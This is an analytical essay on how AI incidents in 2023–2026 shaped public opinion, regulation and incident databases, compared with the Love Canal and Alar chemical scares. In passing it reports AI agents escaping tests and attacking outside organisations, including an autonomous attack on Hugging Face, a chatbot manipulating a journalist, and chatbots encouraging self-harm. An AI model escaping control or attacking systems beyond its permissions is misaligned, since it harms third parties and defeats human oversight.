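The partisan gap may have grown from May to September. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought so, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Different pollsters ran the two polls, so this is only weak evidence of a change. If the change is real, alarming news may be increasing disagreement about AI more than it increases average concern.

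### Headlines and a fatal crash

Experiments can isolate the effect of news because researchers randomly assign who sees which story. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about survival made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

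Alarming stories change what people say, at least for a short time. They don't seem to crowd out other worries, which matters to anyone who fears that a cascade about extinction would make legislators forget about discrimination or fraud. But people in these experiments had to look at the headlines, which were about possible catastrophes rather than actual incidents. A closer test would give some people an accurate account of the Hugging Face attack, give others an unrelated story, and question both groups again a month later.

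Polls taken before and after a real accident suggest what such a test might find. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car then rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to the motoring association AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Slips* (2018). It was still 71% in early 2019. This looks like a 10-point effect that lasted most of a year.

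But in early 2017, AAA had found 78% of drivers afraid. The crash may have reversed a real improvement in trust, or the 63% may have been an unusually low reading that would have risen anyway. More frequent polls would have helped show which. The crash also gave people a clear reason to fear self-driving cars, which AAA had asked about, whereas the Hugging Face attack gave an ordinary chatbot user much less reason to expect harm in daily life. Incidents may therefore change attitudes to a particular product more than attitudes to AI in general.

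### Jobs, data centres and incidents

The largest recent change in opinion was about data centres. Opposition to building new ones in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between early 2026 and the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 17 points. The increase was slightly larger among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain it. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

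This happened without a general rise in alarm about AI. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40% and support for regulation rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. People were also not hearing more about AI than before. They may have been reacting to what data centres would do to their electricity bills. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, and 21% named job losses.

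Fears about jobs have grown more slowly. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and from 61% to 73% among people under 30. Gallup found a similar change when it asked about the next ten years, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. No single accident seems to have caused either increase. People may be learning from their experience at work or repeating a prediction that everyone around them makes, but we can't tell which from these polls.

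The 14-point jump in concern in Pew's series between December 2022 and summer 2023 is the best candidate for a national cascade. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group at about the same time, while prominent researchers and executives were publicly warning about AI. But millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time, and many may have been worried by what it could do rather than by the warnings.

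Compared with these changes, the incidents of 2026 explain little of the movement in general concern. Quinnipiac University polls are consistent with a rise of about 3 points by late September, but equally consistent with no rise. In the same polling, even after a summer dominated by an autonomous attack, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. All of these polls predate the encryption rumour.

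YouGov's September poll suggests that incidents may still have influenced how seriously people take the risks. But about two-thirds of Americans already thought the government was doing too little about AI before the attack. Legislators who wanted a new law did not need an incident to create public support, though they may have needed one to get their colleagues to spend time on an issue that almost no voter names as the most important.

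## AI incidents that led to rules

Regulators have sometimes acted within weeks of an AI incident, while legislatures have usually taken more than a year. The main reason is that an agency that already has authority over personal data, phone calls or driverless cars can issue an order as soon as it is worried, but a legislature has to agree on a text and pass it. The quick actions seem to have done little lasting damage, though some also achieved little.

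### Matching incidents to rules

Lupo, who described how accidents shaped road and air safety rules, also looked for a link between incidents and rules in AI. Lupo compared three public databases of AI incidents with 108 sets of ethical guidelines and the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft covered the most common kinds of incident, such as unreliable systems, breaches of privacy and discrimination. But its list of high-risk uses omitted self-driving vehicles, which accounted for almost 9% of incidents in one database. The list did include several uses in the justice system, which accounted for only 11 incidents in another.

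A match between topics doesn't show that incidents caused the rules, and Lupo doesn't claim it does. Lupo suggests that the controversy over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, may have led the Commission to list criminal risk assessment. That is plausible, but there is no evidence from the people who wrote the draft. Some of the incidents probably happened after the Commission published the draft, since two of the databases extended into 2022. All three databases also relied on volunteers and press coverage, so they partly measured what journalists found interesting.

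Following one incident to one rule gives better evidence about timing, although the rule may have been coming anyway.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers, according to iubenda, which sells privacy compliance software. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* (Gupta, 2024) puts the number of Italians affected at about 440.

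Ten days after the bug, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. Liguori and Foco (2023) note that the Garante's urgent investigation followed both the breach and months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT. The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, so it needed no new legislation.

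Most of the Garante's conditions for lifting the order had little to do with the bug. According to its *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and give a different legal justification for that use. Users had to declare that they were adults. OpenAI also had to introduce a stronger age check by the end of September to keep out children under 13, and older children without their parents' consent.

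ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. At first, a child could get past the age check by lying.

Economists were able to measure some of the harm because Italian programmers lost access overnight while programmers elsewhere kept it. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that users' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The effect on people who did lose access may have been larger, because some Italians got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers' hourly output on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working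 days after the ban, then recovered.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found a more mixed pattern. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. The order therefore did harm, though probably not for long. Nobody seems to have measured how much privacy Italians gained.

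After a 19-month investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator, which had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024. The Garante's earlier order, which took ten days, did change the product.

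### The fake Biden call

On January 21, 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. It suggested that voting in that week's primary would prevent them from voting in November. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, announced that a 1991 law on robocalls covered voices generated by AI. Callers who use such a voice generally need the recipient's consent and must identify themselves at the start of the message.

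The FCC had done most of the work on its ruling before the call. FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) repeats a position from an inquiry the agency opened in November 2023. Twenty-six state attorneys general had supported that position five days before the call. A telephone industry association also asked the FCC to confirm it, and no commenter objected. A week before the ruling, the FCC's chair said she had proposed to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal," as Cooley's *FCC* (2024) reports. Her wording overstated the change, because the FCC was confirming what an existing law meant.

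Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. He testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI because he was worried about the lack of rules, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. If that was his motive, he was an availability entrepreneur who created his own example. But he was facing decades in prison, which gave him good reason to claim a public-spirited motive.

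The ruling had little to do with what happened to Kramer. The FCC fined him $6 million under a different law, which forbids callers to falsify their caller ID, according to its *FORFEITURE ORDER* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Late that year he was still refusing to pay the fine and the $22,500 a federal judge had awarded to three voters.

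The FCC's ruling now carries less legal weight. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) describes a Supreme Court decision that freed federal district courts from having to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law. Judges may well agree with the FCC anyway, since a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The Cruise suspension

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The state's rules on self-driving cars already gave the department this power.

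The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, though Cruise disputed this. If the officials were right, the suspension looks much less like panic, because a regulator that depends on a company's own crash reports has good reason to stop the company's cars once it no longer trusts those reports.

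The suspension also applied only to Cruise. Its rival Waymo kept its permits and continued carrying passengers in San Francisco. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and later paid federal penalties, including $500,000 for submitting a false report about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension probably contributed, but GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Cruise's fleet was too small for injury counts to show whether the suspension made the streets safer.

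### Sexual deepfakes

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The Take It Down Act became law about 480 days later, on May 19, 2025, with support from both parties (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz first introduced the bill in 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026), but members of Congress had been proposing since at least 2016 to make it a federal crime to share real intimate images without consent. Cruz also stressed an October 2023 incident in which a boy made fake nude pictures of girls at his Texas school. That incident may have done more to get the bill written than the Swift images, which made the problem famous.

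The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. CyberScoop reported that prosecutors could use this part immediately, while platforms got a year to prepare for the rest. Since May 19, 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove such an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. They risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

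The FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces this duty, also takes complaints about platforms that offer no way to request removal. The FTC (2026) suggests that companies give each request a tracking number and update victims on its progress. This should be easy for Meta but could be a burden for a small forum run by volunteers. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites the day after enforcement began.

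The Take It Down Act may lead platforms to remove lawful pictures to be safe. If a moderator thinks a removal request has a 5% chance of being valid, and the FTC would notice a wrongful refusal, refusing carries an expected penalty of about $2,650. That is far more than one picture is worth to most sites, and the Act has no penalty for removing a lawful one. It also lacks two safeguards found in the similar takedown system in American copyright law, which lets people contest the removal of material they posted and allows damages for knowingly false requests.

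After little more than six months of enforcement, there seem to be no good figures on wrongful removals or on how many victims have benefited. The criminal ban has led to at least one conviction. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* describes a 37-year-old man from Ohio who used more than 120 AI platforms and models.

Because of the year of preparation, the removal duty was still more than four months away in early January 2026, when users of X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. The EU also added a ban on "nudifier" apps to its AI Act, reportedly effective from December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

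Minnesota went further than Congress by banning AI tools that add a realistic "intimate part" to an image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). The law came about four months after the Grok images, but the bill dated from early 2025. With support from the US Justice Department, xAI sued five days before the law took effect on August 1.

In September a federal judge let Minnesota enforce its law against nudification apps while xAI's lawsuit continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The judge mainly objected that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). On October 2 an appeals court temporarily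 blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Neither order settles whether the law violates free speech.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks the new law clearly violates the First Amendment. He argues that it is far too broad compared with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The older law applies only to people who intentionally share an image without consent, and it has seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment and research.

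Minnesota's legislature had a tested law to use as a model and more than a year to study it, so haste is a poor explanation for the drafting. It could not simply have copied the old law, because a penalty for sharing an image applies only once the image exists, and Minnesota wanted to stop companies from providing the tools that make such images.

### Teenagers' deaths and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In January 2025, a California senator introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. That August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 593 days after Setzer's death and 48 days after the Raines' lawsuit.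 The law can look slow or hasty depending on which case people treat as its trigger.

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Companies must also disclose that their chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect in January 2026, and companies must start reporting their crisis referrals to the state in July 2027.

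Some of these rules may do very little. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' remarks were made up, but the notice evidently did not protect Setzer. The rules for minors depend on what the company knows about a user's age, which gives it some reason not to ask. Requiring proof of age would remove that incentive, but adults might have to hand over an identity document or scan their faces to use a chatbot.

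Some children's groups withdrew their support for California's chatbot bill after late amendments weakened it. On the day Governor Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought that one might stop minors from using such chatbots altogether. Other states passed chatbot laws in 2026. But Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before California's law took effect, so the lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed that product more than the legislation did.

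### Incidents that produced no rule

These cases are unusual because they led to rules. Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database, one of the three that Lupo used, had collected more than 1,200 incidents since 2020, including 279 in 2025. Even if 100 of those incidents had led to rules, more than nine in ten would not have. The share of all AI incidents that lead to rules is probably even lower, because the database depends on journalism and, as Hoffmann warns, overrepresents incidents that grab attention.

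Some famous incidents led to no federal law. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. That May, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Congress passed no law in response to either, and by December 4, 2026, it had passed none in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

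Regulators' existing powers explain part of the difference. No American agency licensed chatbots in 2023, and Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations within days, before anyone could have legislated. But regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had the same privacy law as the Garante, and they investigated ChatGPT too but left it running. By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The new statutes also followed incidents with sympathetic victims, many of them children, whereas the Pentagon picture mostly just hurt a few traders briefly.

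| Incident | Time to rule | Rule | Text already available? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT breach, March 2023 | 10 days | Order to stop processing Italians' data | Not needed | Lifted after about four weeks; later fine annulled |
| Fake Biden call, January 2024 | 18 days | Ruling that AI voices need consent | Yes | In force, but district courts need not follow it |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | 22 days | Suspension of driverless permits | Not needed | GM has closed the robotaxi business |
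| Grok images, January 2026 | About 4 months | Minnesota ban on nudification tools | Yes | Temporarily blocked in October |
| Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | About 480 days | Federal crime and 48-hour removal duty | Partly | In force |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | 593 days | California safeguards for companion chatbots | No | In force |
| Bing's conversations, February 2023 | No rule | None | No | Microsoft changed the product |
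| Fake Pentagon picture, May 2023 | No rule | None | No | No federal law followed |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | No federal law | None | No | Bills before Congress |

The three agency actions took 17 days on average, and the federal and Californian statutes took about 30 times as long. These times are not directly comparable, because the Italian and Californian agencies each gave an order to one company and the FCC interpreted a 32-year-old law, while the statutes created new duties for a whole industry.

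### How the six predictions fared

The prediction that a quick rule will reuse existing material fits these cases best. Each of the three agencies relied on powers it already had, and Minnesota already had a bill. SB 243 took longest, and nobody had drafted it when Setzer died. But if Raine's case was the real trigger, California already had a bill too, so the result depends on which case counts as the trigger, which is debatable.

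Legislators proposed more than they passed. Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate approved it that July, but the session ended without a House vote. Most bills fail even in years without such incidents, so this episode is weak evidence that the images made any difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether rules written after an incident target its most vivid feature. The suicide procedure in California's chatbot law, SB 243, does, but the law's break reminders address a more general worry about compulsive use. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set conditions for ChatGPT after a data breach, but they mostly concerned training data and children. Regulators seem to use incidents as an occasion to raise concerns they already had.

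California's statute is 14 months old and the federal one 18, so it is too early to say whether they will outlast the alarm. The agencies' actions have been less durable. The Garante meant its order to be temporary, but the FCC did not expect its ruling to stop being binding after 16 months.

Industry influenced most of these rules. Telephone companies asked for the FCC's ruling because they wanted clarity. Technology companies lobbied against California's stricter chatbot bill, and OpenAI and xAI fought their regulators in court. Cruise had much less influence, probably because the department no longer trusted it.

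The idea that preparation matters more than speed has the least support. The FCC's well-prepared ruling has had little visible effect, and Minnesota's legislators had more than a year to produce a law that a court has blocked for now. The Garante acted in ten days and got concrete changes. The downsides were modest because the agency set conditions and lifted its order once OpenAI met them, which fits the narrower prediction that a quick rule works better if an agency can correct it. The Take It Down Act is much less flexible. If its 48-hour deadline leads to many wrongful removals, the FTC can enforce it leniently, but only Congress can change it.

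## How AI alarms differ from chemical scares in speed, scale and evidence

The usual examples of availability cascades, Love Canal and Alar, both involved chemicals. AI failures become public faster, and investigators can settle some claims about them within days. But there are also far more of them, nobody knows exactly how much AI use produced them, and companies hold much of the evidence.

### Speed

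| Alarm | Time to national attention | Time to correction or confirmation | Time to official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal | About 2 years from the first local news reports | Health effects still uncertain 30 years later | State emergency after about 2 years; federal law 28 months later |
| Alar | A decade or so from the first tumour studies | EPA cut its risk estimate 3 years after the broadcast | EPA cancelled food uses 9 months after the broadcast |
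| Attack on Hugging Face | Within 2 weeks of disclosure | OpenAI identified its models after 5 days | No federal law after nearly 5 months |
| RSA rumour | About 5 days from Aaronson's first post | Anthropic published its papers after 5 days | US agencies issued a statement after 7 days |

Social media explains less of this difference than one might expect, because people reacted quickly to alarms before it existed. Parents stopped buying apples within weeks of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, and President Clinton ordered a review of aviation security eight days after Flight 800 crashed. With Alar, the delay came between the laboratory findings and the broadcast. An AI failure can avoid that delay because it often happens in a product people already use, and they can publish a screenshot the same day.

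The table also over-represents fast AI cases, because those cause alarm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. The scandal looks much more like Love Canal than the RSA rumour, since it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm can be said to have ended.

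Official action has not sped up as much as attention has. On December 4, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, after both reported that their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. This was nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Audiences, users and triggers

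The Alar broadcast and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have reached audiences of similar size. AI alarms and chemical scares differ more in how many people the product or chemical reaches. Officials moved about 940 families from Love Canal. Alar could have reached most of the 250 million Americans of the time, though growers had treated only about a tenth of the 1988 apple crop. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025.

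If a product with 850 million weekly users seriously harmed one in a million of them each week, that would be 850 people a week. Newspapers could run a different true story every day for years, although the risk to a typical user would be tiny.

Some tragedies will also follow chatbot use by coincidence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, so one has to read the conversations to judge whether it contributed. But because so many people have these conversations, a chatbot that makes them even slightly more dangerous could cause many deaths.

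A chemical scare usually concerns one substance or one site, whereas the OECD's monitor records about 30 AI incidents and hazards a day. If one in 2,000 of them set off a national alarm, there would be five or six alarms a year.

### How the databases count incidents

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that relies mainly on news reports, many of them submitted by the public. Its editors group reports of the same event under one number. According to Paeth and colleagues, the editors include any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system, so the allegation in an entry may be unproven.

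Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828.

These numbers don't measure the size or severity of each incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. That would be about 160,000 a day, yet a database could record the whole episode as one incident. In the 2026 roundup, a fake picture of a missing puppy that scammers used to demand money has one incident number, as does a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system allegedly played a part.

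The AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of human editors. It starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and then checks the individual articles. Another model summarises each event and looks for duplicates, but the OECD does not verify the stories.

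On December 5, 2026, the monitor had about 19,660 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It had about 18,935 when its newest entry was from November 10, so it grew by about 29 a day. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a peak of 435 a month at the start of the year, or about 14 a day. The pace may therefore have doubled during 2026, but the OECD has also been reprocessing older entries, which could have changed the total.

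The software makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a story that stays in the news can count several times. In early December, bank staff in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated pictures. The monitor classified this as an incident, although the man lost nothing and the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

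### When alarm becomes part of the count

Because both databases depend on the news, alarm can raise their counts. If a frightening incident leads editors to assign more reporters to AI, the reporters will find more incidents, and the counts will rise even if AI has not become more dangerous. Journalists can then cite the counts as evidence of growing danger.

The OECD's monitor goes further by counting some warnings as hazards. Its entries for early December 2026 include a speech about catastrophic AI risks by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Bill Gates's appeal to Congress, and a prediction of human extinction by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Investors sold Bitcoin because they feared AI would break its encryption, and the monitor recorded that fear as two separate hazards. Anyone who cites the total as evidence of danger is therefore partly citing other people's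 warnings and fears.

A database can also make news directly. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model." Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds" (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The newspaper described the post as a study, though the post may still have been right about the fraud.

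Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies for which news-based incident counts can be compared with better records. California makes companies that test them report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.123 between the monthly collisions in these reports and the monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database, so variation in one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in news coverage didn't raise the correlation much.

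The people who run the databases acknowledge these problems. Atherton warned that a cluster of entries from Kosovo appeared partly because he chose to search the local press. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure the rate of harm either, because it would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

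### The missing exposure base

Suppose an AI product causes 100 incidents in 10 million uses one year, and 200 incidents in 30 million uses the next. Incidents have doubled, but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million uses to 6.7. A campaigner who says that harm has doubled and a company that says its product is a third safer would both be telling the truth.

News coverage can distort the trend much more. If journalists report 10% of the incidents in the first year and 30% in the second, a database will show a sixfold increase, from 10 to 60, even though the true rate falls by a third.

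Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

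News data on the same question looked very different. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but these included duplicates and general stories about the problem. After the researchers removed them, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The failure rate estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures about its own users and models to every chatbot. The researchers' uncertainty model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while the failure rate fell. 4 million bad conversations would be a serious problem whatever the failure rate.

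*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines news-reported incidents, lawsuits and companies' own enforcement figures into one index, and several measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of about 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The rate still fell when any single data source was removed. But the data cover only three years, and the incident index mixes real harms with accounts that companies banned before they did damage. The ratio also doesn't measure severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, even as typical use becomes safer.

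### What a count can't find

Besides favouring dramatic events, the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

For example, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) looked for harms to workers in both databases. The AI Incident Database had no category for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", checked the matches by hand and found 57 labour incidents. Searching for "scheduling" found only 6 of them, while "hiring" found 21 along with 23 irrelevant ones. The OECD labelled workers in 600 American incidents over 19 months, but it used the same label for people whose jobs AI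 had changed and for the engineers who build AI.

Entertainment is probably over-represented too, because the Hollywood strikes received so much coverage. A warehouse worker who loses shifts because of a scheduling program is unlikely to make the news. Better labels would help legislators find the cases that journalists have already covered, but only surveys or employers' records could reveal the rest.

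Abraham and colleagues propose a way to use such poor data. Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they describe an epidemic by its phase. The proposal does the same for each type of AI incident:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though some may exist |
| Rare occurrence | A few scattered cases, with a very low rate |
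| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards have reduced their rate and severity |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor |

Experts would choose the phase rather than software. The researchers' statistical model classified self-driving car incidents from news reports alone, and its results matched the official collision data in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

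This is a sensible response to bad data, because a panel can consider facts missing from the model. But it leaves a lot to judgement. Under the researchers' six-phase rules, deepfakes were "endemic, mitigated," but the researchers used "unmitigated" in their main findings because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. The two labels would lead to very different headlines. A panel whose members have all read the same alarming stories could also start a cascade of its own, so it should publish its reasons and any dissenting votes.

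### Who can check the evidence

| Claim | Who could check it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals reached homes beside Love Canal | Government laboratories | Months |
| The waste made residents ill | Epidemiologists with state records | Decades, with no firm answer |
| Alar's breakdown product causes tumours in mice | Toxicology laboratories | About 3 years |
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Both companies, from their logs | 5 days |
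| Anthropic's new method threatens today's encryption | Cryptographers, from its papers | Days |
| AI has found other weaknesses in encryption | The companies and government agencies | No public check |
| Future AI will be catastrophic | Nobody yet | Unknown |

A chemical's toxicity doesn't change, so researchers can test it again. When the early tests of Alar's breakdown product turned out to be flawed, the EPA could order new ones. Researchers could also measure chemicals in blood that New York had stored since 1978.

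An AI model may change before anyone finishes studying it. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers in about 60% of conversations about self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. A warning that was correct in July would have been badly out of date by October. A finding that a model is safe can become outdated just as quickly if an update makes the model worse.

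Past rates are also a weak guide to more capable systems. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. They argue that insurers therefore can't wait for loss data to accumulate, as they normally would. A year of records about a chatbot that can only answer questions would reveal little about an agent that can delete a company's files.

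Companies hold much of the evidence that does exist. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory told Epoch that the agents were publicly available models, but Epoch could not verify which ones, so its report named none. Hoffmann points out that outsiders generally can't tell which model is behind a harmful system, and Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

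Reporting laws don't yet fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to only a few developers and extreme events, and they don't require anyone to publish the reports either. In the Alar case, Uniroyal had to run the tests, but the EPA published an analysis of the results that anyone could dispute. California's rules for self-driving cars show that a government can demand similar openness about AI, including data on how much it is used.

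Yet in some ways AI is much easier to investigate than a chemical. Hugging Face had its own log of the July attack before it knew who was responsible. Anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon and see how often it fails. This tests the product itself, whereas scientists had to estimate Alar's danger to children from tumours in mice. But ten short conversations may not reveal a failure that appears only after thousands of messages, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model at all.

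### When companies announce the danger

Uniroyal and the apple industry insisted that Alar was safe, whereas some AI companies publicise the dangers of their own technology, though not always. This reversal makes it harder to know whom to believe.

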